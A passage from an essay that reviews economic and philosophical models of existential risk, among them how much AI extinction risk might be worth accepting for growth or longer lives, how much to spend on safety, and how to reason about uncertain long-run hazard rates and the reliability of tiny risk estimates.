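Expected value also ignores who bears the risk, since it adds the deaths of people alive today to the loss of people who would never be born. Thorstad grants that protecting the present generation could by itself justify some safety measures, and his argument doesn't count against those.

Finally, the models assume that later centuries are good. If v were negative, reducing extinction risk would make the expected future worse. Muñoz Morán lists futures with negative value as a subject for later work.

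## Accepting risk in return for benefits

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nobody sensible would agree. Yet most people would accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that cured an otherwise fatal disease. The risk of death is the same in both cases, so perhaps whether a level of risk is acceptable always depends on what people gain by taking it.

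Kent accepted part of this when he allowed that valuable research might justify a somewhat higher risk. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's policy model likewise trades consumption against safety. Comparing benefits with deaths requires a common unit, which economists usually derive from what people will give up to lower their own chance of dying.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that can run an advanced AI system for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (Jones says he made up the 1% for illustration.) To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. After T years of use,

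consumption = c₀e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

where c₀ is present consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) the wellbeing from one more unit. Another year of AI gains g × c × u′(c) and costs δ × u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which is when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v(c) to reach 10. With a 2% risk, g/δ is 5, which is already below v(c), so society should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

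The total risk society accepts on the way from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, so growth can raise wellbeing without limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's figures for a γ of 2, present wellbeing is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth.

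To apply the rule to the civilisation with a yearly risk of 0.1%, we can suppose that it must accept this risk to get ordinary growth of 2% a year. With logarithmic utility, it should accept the risk for 700 years, by which time the total risk is 50%. With a γ of 2, it should stop after about 55 years, when people are three times as rich and the total risk has reached 5%. The same yearly risk stops being acceptable because richer people benefit less from further growth and have more to lose.

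For the same reason, Jones expects poor people to be more willing to accept risk than rich ones. At a γ of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should tolerate a risk of up to 4% a year. But the formula can't show what risk the world's poorest people would accept, because it implies, absurdly, that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death.

Population size and the rate at which society discounts the future cancel out of Jones's condition, because every generation shares both the gain and the danger. So counting later generations makes no difference, provided that without AI they would stay at today's standard of living. But with ordinary growth of 2% a year, consumption would rise by 57% in about 23 years even without AI, and 55-fold in 200 years. People born in the year 3000 would therefore gain almost nothing from the gamble on AI, but they would never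 exist if it failed.

### Longer lives

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth. Without AI, consumption rises by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, society takes a single risk at the start, and survivors get either 10% growth or, in an extreme case, infinite consumption immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

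| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, but that limit doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk.

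Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if lives get longer. The increase is partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. But he gets a similar result with a fixed number of births. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and someone who judges outcomes by total wellbeing would accept a 50% chance of extinction in return.

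These results again assume that the benefit never comes any other way. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within a century, the gamble would help only the people who live before then, while putting everyone later at risk too. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Paying for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth paying to make it less dangerous. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

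In his main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If only the interests of people already alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. If those people also care about one future generation as large as their own, the best spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year and the risk falls to 0.56%.

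Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP for selfish people and 18.4% for those who care about one more generation. But in a third of the simulations for selfish people, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

The civilisation at 0.1% a year runs a risk of about 1% every decade, the same as in Jones's main case. If safety spending worked as he assumes, its people would have selfish reasons to spend around a sixth of their income on it. But with Jones's other numbers unchanged, they would have no selfish reason to spend anything once the risk fell to 0.1% per decade. If that risk recurred every decade, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

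### Whether awareness of risk weakens the motive to reduce it

In Jones's spending model, raising the initial risk from 0.5% to 2% raises the optimal spending to reduce it from 8.3% to 23.2% of GDP. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a higher risk may instead lead to less spending, because people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the future.

In one model, each person dies of ordinary causes with probability m a year, and everyone dies together with probability M. Selfish people value next year's consumption at (1 − M)(1 − m) of this year's, since either kind of death would stop them enjoying it. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can partly ignore their own deaths, because their children will be there to consume instead. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out, and they value next year's consumption at 1 −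 M of this year's. M remains because extinction would kill their descendants too.

Suppose m is 1% and people revise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%. Selfish people's discount rate rises from about 1.1% to 2%. For people who care about their descendants, it rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, so the revision most shortens the horizon of those who had been looking furthest ahead. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger could make societies less willing to pay for long-term safety, which would make extinction more likely.

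Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe a measure will lower the risk, and who may therefore support it. This is a very large exception, since lowering the risk is the whole purpose of a safety measure. Their model also derives only a discount rate and doesn't include a decision about prevention. Jones gets the opposite result partly because the danger in his model comes once, so the people saved have normal lives ahead of them. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the danger returns every year and shortens whatever future a measure protects. Thorstad's result for a constant risk falls between the two, since halving this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is. The paradox is therefore most convincing for people who think the danger is permanent and that little can be done about it.

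### Faster science and engineered pandemics

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applies the same kind of reasoning to a choice funders already face. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also soon enable small groups to engineer deadly viruses. Clancy compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. The pause would lose a year of discoveries but delay the dangerous period by a year.

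He introduces the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science adds about 0.125% to the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. It also exposes both descendants to one more year of danger, with a probability d of death. The parent should be indifferent when

2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

so d is about 0.19%. Clancy's fuller models put the break-even point at roughly 0.12% to 0.15%.

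He uses the 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate the actual danger. He infers that engineered pandemics will raise yearly mortality by 0.0021% on the superforecasters' forecasts and by 0.0385% on those of the biological risk experts, of whom there were only 14. Both figures are well below the break-even point, so science would be worth its risks on either group's forecasts if pandemics could kill many people but never end civilisation.

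Extinction makes the answer much less clear. The experts' answers imply a yearly extinction risk from engineered pathogens of 0.0228%, more than 100 times the 0.0002% implied by the superforecasters' answers. Using the experts' figure, faster science isn't worth the risk in one version of Clancy's model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 11,000 years using the superforecasters' figure.

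A civilisation that faces a constant 0.1% existential risk a year has a future worth about 1,000 years of present welfare. It should therefore slow science down if the experts are right and speed it up if the superforecasters are right. Someone who expects humanity to last a million good years should reject faster science on either forecast. People should accept less risk for the sake of progress now if they expect the rest of the future to be safer.

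Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He notes that both groups expect the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to fall after 2050. If science eventually makes the world safer, a pause would delay both the start and the end of the dangerous period, and might not shorten it.

### Superintelligence for people now alive

The highest accepted risks come from counting only people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this for AI systems far more capable than humans. He compares building them to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, namely ageing. The average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

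(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%.

This cut-off depends heavily on its assumptions. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would fall to 33%. Discounting later years at 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, lowers it from 97% to about 44%. He also considers people's reluctance to stake the life they have on a much longer one, which makes them somewhat more cautious.

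Waiting is usually possible too. Suppose the risk at launch is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, without discounting, it is best to wait about eight months and launch at a risk of 18.6%. Deaths from ordinary causes during a longer wait would outweigh the further reduction in risk. Across his models, Bostrom generally favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years while researchers test the real system. He adds that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

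Later generations would choose very differently. Delay harms them only through the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety work would no longer reduce the launch risk by more than that year's background risk. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 0.07% a year. With the same 20% starting risk and the same rate of progress, the best wait is about 33 years, and the risk at launch is 0.65%.

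| Whose interests count | Wait | Risk at launch | Humanity's chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 months | 18.6% | 81% |
| All later generations | 33 years | 0.65% | 97% |

The second row assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers and that the future is long enough for a 33-year delay to matter little. On Bostrom's mortality figures, more than half of the people alive today would die during the wait. Their interests conflict with those of future generations, and better forecasts of AI risk would not remove that conflict.

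Bostrom said explicitly that his analysis covers only existing people. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had set aside a companion analysis focused on existential risk, which "might never get done". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclosure is not enough. He objects that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which question to publish on first, and fears that policymakers will treat the answer as advice. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. People care about their descendants and about the world continuing, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out.

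### Who gains and who could consent

Even among people now alive, Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while someone young and comfortable loses less by waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favor an earlier launch. But the risk falls on everyone, including people who would have preferred to wait.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent and survival, since a patient agrees to the operation and other people live on if it fails. Jones notes a similar problem with his own models, which treat the certain death of 10% of people as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people feel extinction is worse and would want lower risk limits than his.

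Consent to a shared risk is hard to define. Häggström points out that if every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and many that have made people richer would have been blocked. Any weaker requirement exposes some people to a risk they refused. He settles for democratic consent from a well-informed public, and in his reply to Bostrom he suggests the support of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be much fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, but it couldn't include future people, who have the most to lose and whose interests the living majority might well override.

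Accepting a risk once also doesn't mean accepting it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new AI model. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, extinction would be more likely than not.

### A safe, poor future or a riskier, better one

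So far, the benefits have gone mainly to people living soon after the gamble. Some choices would instead affect how good life is for as long as humanity lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the value of any action into two parts:

(change in the chance of survival) × (value of the future without the action)

\+ (new chance of survival) × (change in the value of a surviving future)

In the earlier example of the world government, the loss in the second part outweighs the gain in the first.

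A lasting improvement can fairly easily justify a one-time existential risk, but it has to be enormous to justify a risk that recurs. Suppose humanity can choose a cautious path with a 99% chance of survival or a bolder one with a 90% chance. If the risk comes only once, the bolder path is better in expectation if it leads to a future at least 10% more valuable. If the same risks recur every century, the cautious path offers an expected 99 centuries and the bolder one only 9, so life on the bolder path would have to be 11 times better.

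People disagree about whether a future could be 11 times better than a decent one. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of 100 billion happy, free people at peace, and accepts that it would defy common sense to trade that world for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has a ceiling not far above such a world, society should usually choose safety, for much the same reason that Jones's society stops gambling once γ is above 1. The essay concludes that this is too weak a reason to focus only on survival. Humanity could also survive but end up far below the ceiling. Under a permanent dictator, for instance, society could be anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted.

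If a future is safe but poor, its people can still grow richer, or take the risk themselves once it is smaller. But people trapped under bad institutions may never get another choice, so the essay recommends delaying irreversible decisions and adding clauses to major treaties that require countries to reauthorise them.

A permanent safety measure can sacrifice far more value than a temporary one. Suppose a measure halves the quality of life and removes a one-off 1% risk to a future worth 99 centuries. Removing the risk is worth about one century. The measure is worth having if it lasts for a century, because it sacrifices only half a century of value, but not if it can never be repealed, because it then sacrifices about 50 centuries.

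## When the future rate is unknown

Most of the comparisons so far treat a civilisation's yearly risk as a known number, but nobody knows even roughly what it will be in the distant future. Averaging the possible rates and using the result as the yearly risk gives badly wrong answers over long periods.

Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.2% or 1 in 10 million. The average is 0.1%, the same as for the civilisation in the running example. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is about 10^−435. But the true rate has an even chance of being the low one, which would give humanity a 90% chance of lasting that long. The high rate adds practically nothing, so the overall chance is half of 90%, or about 45%.

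The 45% is correct, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances in each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Averaging the rates gives the right risk for the first year, but becomes less accurate each year after that. A civilisation with the high rate is less likely to survive, so the longer a civilisation has survived, the more likely it is to have the low rate. The table shows the effective yearly risk, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if humanity has survived until then and still doesn't know which rate it faces.

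| Years from now | Chance that the rate is the high one, given survival | Effective yearly risk | Chance of surviving until then | The same at a constant 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.09% | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.024% | 57% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 1.8% | 0.0036% | 51% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 million | practically zero | 1 in 10 million | 45% | about 10^−435 |

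The effective risk falls even though the world never gets safer. A commenter on one of Thorstad's forum posts asked readers to imagine waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century, and doubted that they would expect the world to be as dangerous as it is today. Another participant pointed out that the example assumes humanity has survived. In the table, people alive 2,000 years from now can be 98% confident that they face the low rate. People today can't be that confident, because they don't yet know whether humanity will survive that long.

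If the possible rates extend down to zero, the effective risk keeps falling. Suppose every constant risk per century between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), which is about 1 in 10,000 for a million years. This chance still shrinks towards zero, but slowly. If the rate is constant but unknown, humanity's chance of lasting forever is the probability that the rate is exactly zero.

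### Weitzman's lowest rate

Economists know this result from work on interest rates. When governments assess projects with distant effects, such as nuclear waste disposal, they usually discount those effects, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to discount when nobody knows the right rate for later centuries.

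He averaged the present values instead of the rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, $1,000 paid in 200 years is worth either $135 or 5 cents today, an average of about $68. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $2.48.

Suppose scenario j has probability p_j and a constant rate r_j. The effective rate at time t is

R(t) = Σ w_j r_j, where w_j = p_j e^(−r_j t) / Σ p_i e^(−r_i t)

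The weight of each higher-rate scenario shrinks exponentially relative to that of the lowest-rate scenario, so R(t) falls towards the lowest rate that has any probability. Weitzman also showed that, at any moment, R(t) falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates. In the example with two rates, the initial variance is one in a million, so the effective risk falls by about 0.01 percentage points in the first century.

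For existential risk, e^(−r_j t) is the chance of surviving to time t in scenario j, and w_j is the probability of that scenario given survival. Making the lowest rate less likely only delays its effect. If the 1 in 10 million rate had a 1% probability instead of 50%, humanity would have to survive about 2,300 years before that rate became the more likely of the two. Humanity's chance of lasting a million years would be 0.9%, which is low but far higher than 10^−435.

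Economists argued for years about whether Weitzman was right. Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite result: the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate. Freeman (2010) sided with Weitzman, proving that the future-value rule can reject projects that would raise expected wellbeing. The dispute doesn't affect survival probabilities, because there is only one way to average them under the laws of probability.

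### The Stern Review's 0.1%

The running example's rate of 0.1% a year is also well known in climate economics. The Stern Review, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, discounted future people's welfare only because they might never exist, not merely because they live later. It set this discount at 0.1% a year. The discount also solved a technical problem, since total welfare over an endless future can be infinite, which makes it impossible to compare policies.

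For climate policy over the next century or two, the exact rate matters fairly little. A constant rate of 0.1% a year gives people living 100 years from now about 90% of the weight of people alive today. Over a century, it also gives almost the same chance of survival as the uncertain pair of rates, as the table above shows.

This discount rate becomes a problem when people treat it as an estimate of extinction risk and apply it to thousands of years. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Matthew Rendall calculates that the rate implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years. He finds the implied risk for one century depressing but reasonably plausible, and the figures for longer periods far too pessimistic. Stern needed a workable rate for a cost-benefit model, which didn't require it to hold for 10,000 years.

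Rendall also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity has an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The average of the two rates would give a 0.4% chance. The constant rate that gives an 18% chance is about 0.017% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

### The objection to constant rates

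*the discount rate is not zero* defends a constant long-run rate. Its author expects risk to fluctuate unpredictably, and uses an average of 1 in 10,000 a year to represent this. After accounting for a more dangerous initial period, the paper calculates that humanity has an expected 8,200 more years and about a trillion more people ahead of it.

In a reply quoted in the wiki entry *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman objected that this requires near-certainty that civilisation will never reach a stable, safe state. He thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach one, and cites Weitzman to show why even a much lower probability would matter. If the essay's rate and a rate of 1 in 10 million a year were equally likely, humanity could expect about 5 million more years. The essay's author later added that the rate could be far too high or too low, but the estimate of 8,200 years doesn't average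 over that uncertainty.

Critics have made the same objection to Thorstad. One commenter pointed out that even his lowest rate, 1 in 10,000 per century, gives humanity practically no chance of lasting 10 billion years, and called this absurd. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also argues for giving real weight to the possibility that humanity reaches a lasting state of low risk.

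Thorstad replied that in most models, eventual extinction is certain unless risk keeps falling forever, at an exponential rate or faster. He accepts that this could happen but thinks anyone who expects it has to explain why. Risk doesn't need to fall that fast, as the 1/t² schedule showed, and it doesn't need to fall at all if the future is finite and the constant rate is low enough, as Aird's example showed.

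Thorstad is right that a probability needs reasons behind it, but so does confidence that risk will stay high. In the discussion of his post, one participant argued that without positive evidence for an alternative, nobody should give a time of perils less than a 10% chance. Another replied that risk might instead oscillate, drift at random or change in rare jumps, and that high risk would tend to persist under many of these patterns. The first participant then accepted that it might be reasonable to be 90% to 99.9% confident that there is no time of perils. Even the remaining 0.1% matters. If there is a 0.1% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 10 million, and it is otherwise 0.2%, humanity can expect to survive about 10,500 years, compared with 500 if the risk is certain to be 0.2%.

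Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he said it was his subjective judgement, though he felt confident that 0.5% was too low. He does give one reason for doubting that all dangers recur. Nobody yet knows whether a suspected danger such as superintelligent AI is possible, but the answer is the same in every century. If it is impossible, humanity doesn't need repeated good luck to survive it.

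But uncertainty about the rate doesn't always make safety work more valuable. If every century has the same unknown risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whatever that risk is, and therefore also on average. The result changes if this century's risk is known to be high and only the later rate is uncertain. If the risk this century is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, and the later rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1 in 10 million a year, the same cut is worth about 830 centuries. If the later rate were a constant 0.1% a year, the cut would be worth less than a fifth of a century.

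Very low rates can dominate such calculations even if they are very unlikely. In a later paper on climate change, Weitzman noted that a tiny chance of an almost zero discount rate can make expected future damage very large. In the example with two rates, adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a yearly risk of 1 in a trillion would raise humanity's expected survival time from 5 million years to about a billion. But its chance of lasting a million years would still be about 45%. The chance of surviving a stated period is therefore a more reliable measure than expected survival time, which can depend almost entirely on a probability nobody can check.

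### When the shape is unknown too

The examples above average over constant rates, but risk could also rise, fall or depend on what people do. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three kinds of model and found that the assumed pattern of risk largely determines the probability of unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The first has a time of perils, the second lets civilisation move at random between states with different levels of danger, and the third makes risk depend on the growth of technological capability and the quality of governance.

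Very little evidence constrains these models. The natural background rate is the only quantity he considers empirically identified. The expert forecasts he uses are about extinction rather than collapse, so the model needs an extra parameter to connect the two. The forecasts provided almost no information about that parameter, and its estimated value barely changed when they were included.

Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single risk figure for a period as long as 1,000 years mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions. The warning is fair, since his own results run from about 1% to 49%. Giving equal weight to those two extremes would put the chance of surviving the 1,000 years at 75%. The averaging is correct, but the equal weights are a judgement that can barely be tested against the data.

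### Why a tiny risk is hard to prove

Even if a civilisation's yearly risk were as low as 10^−15, Kent's limit for people now alive, its people might never be able to show it.

A record of survival can't provide the evidence. By Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' formula with a 1 in 10 cut-off, humanity would have to survive for about 2.3 million billion years to bring the bound down to 10^−15, and the universe is less than 14 billion years old. Evidence from nature can give a tighter bound when the relevant event happens many times a year, as with cosmic rays, which cause collisions like those in colliders. Otherwise, the case for so low a risk has to rest on theory.

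Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why theory is rarely enough. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second term is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the report had proved that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be 1 in a million, or a billion times Kent's limit.

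A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is higher. The arithmetic may be wrong, as it was in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The model may leave something out. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected the reactions of lithium-7. The underlying theory may also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heated it.

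Even a small chance of error can outweigh a tiny risk estimate, as it did for the Brookhaven collider. Dar and colleagues put the risk of disaster at no more than 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. Researchers had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be there to observe its destruction. The corrected bound was still reassuring, at less than 1 in a trillion a year, but it also depended on a complex model of how planets form.

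*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an even smaller probability. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^−40 that the collider would produce a disastrous black hole. Such a risk would be safe to ignore if the number were right, but the chance that the number is wrong must be far higher than 10^−40.

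Ord and colleagues reject the objection that an error is just as likely to mean the report overstated the risk, because when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid every action that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. They argue that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to be disastrous. They apply the argument to themselves as well. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the 1 in a billion estimate still rises to about 1 in 10 million.

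The weakest part of their argument concerns the chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think it would be bold to assume that without a substantive argument. But the true chance might also be far below 0.15%, because a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger. Kent's limit would require a chance below 1 in 100 billion, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence when the physicists' reasoning has already failed.

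Using several independent safety arguments reduces the risk from error. If four arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 if all four failed, error would contribute 10^−15 to the risk. The main safety paper for the Large Hadron Collider took this approach, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't couldn't shed their electric charge, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. But real arguments share assumptions. A 1 in a million chance of a mistake common to all four would raise the contribution from error to about 1 in a billion, so a limit of 10^−15 could guide the design of a safety case but couldn't realistically certify that a risk was low enough.

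### How reliable are the published estimates?

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims covering 13 kinds of existential hazard. It judged each method by its use of evidence, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily small research groups could apply it, and how useful its results were. No method was best on all four criteria.

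The doomsday argument, which uses our place in human history to estimate how long humanity will last, is easy to apply but scored very low on everything else. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will fail within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20% chance that it will fail within a century. Converted to constant yearly rates, these estimates differ by a factor of about 450.

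Estimates based on historical data still depend on judgement. Two assessments of influenza research both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread, yet their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Another researcher openly selected his evidence on nuclear war to avoid seeming alarmist. Beard and colleagues found that people who study existential risk often keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist. They recommend wider use of structured methods for collecting expert judgement, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning.

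titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Averaging the two extremes gives about 5%, and the average can't fall below half the high estimate, however small the low one is. The highest plausible rate therefore has the most influence on the overall risk over short periods, while the lowest determines the chance of survival over very long ones.

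*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws a more sceptical conclusion. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents involving similar drivers, but nobody has a comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) accepts that the probabilities are imprecise and contested, but argues that people who face an unavoidable choice have to use them anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. The sceptics are right that such numbers can't support fine distinctions, but some decisions don't require that precision.

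### Standards that tolerate rough estimates

Suppose a future civilisation knows only that its yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and considers each equally likely. Its risk over the next century is about 2%, and nine tenths of that comes from the highest rate. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 25%, mostly because its rate might be the lowest of the five.

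It can be confident that it is safer than today's world if Ord's estimate of today's risk is right, because all five rates are lower. It has a 2 in 5 chance of meeting the *Homo* bound on natural risk, so it can't tell whether it meets that bound. As with Ord's revised estimates, a comparison can still be right if both figures are too high by the same factor.

A limit on total risk over a stated period also gives a clear answer. The civilisation's yearly risk is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, but its total risk over a million years is 75%, so it fails a 10% limit. To pass, it would need to be more than 90% confident that its yearly risk was very low. A best guess of 1 in a billion a year wouldn't be enough if there were still a 15% chance that the true rate was 1 in 1,000.

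Trade-offs between risk and benefit are harder to settle when the break-even point is within the range of plausible estimates, as Clancy found for faster science. Choosing between safety measures can be easier. Halving the civilisation's risk, whatever it is, would raise its chance of lasting a million years from 25% to 31%. A measure that lowered either of the two highest possible rates to 1 in 10 million, but left the three lower rates unchanged, would raise that chance to 62%. If the two measures cost about the same, the civilisation can prefer the second without knowing its true rate.
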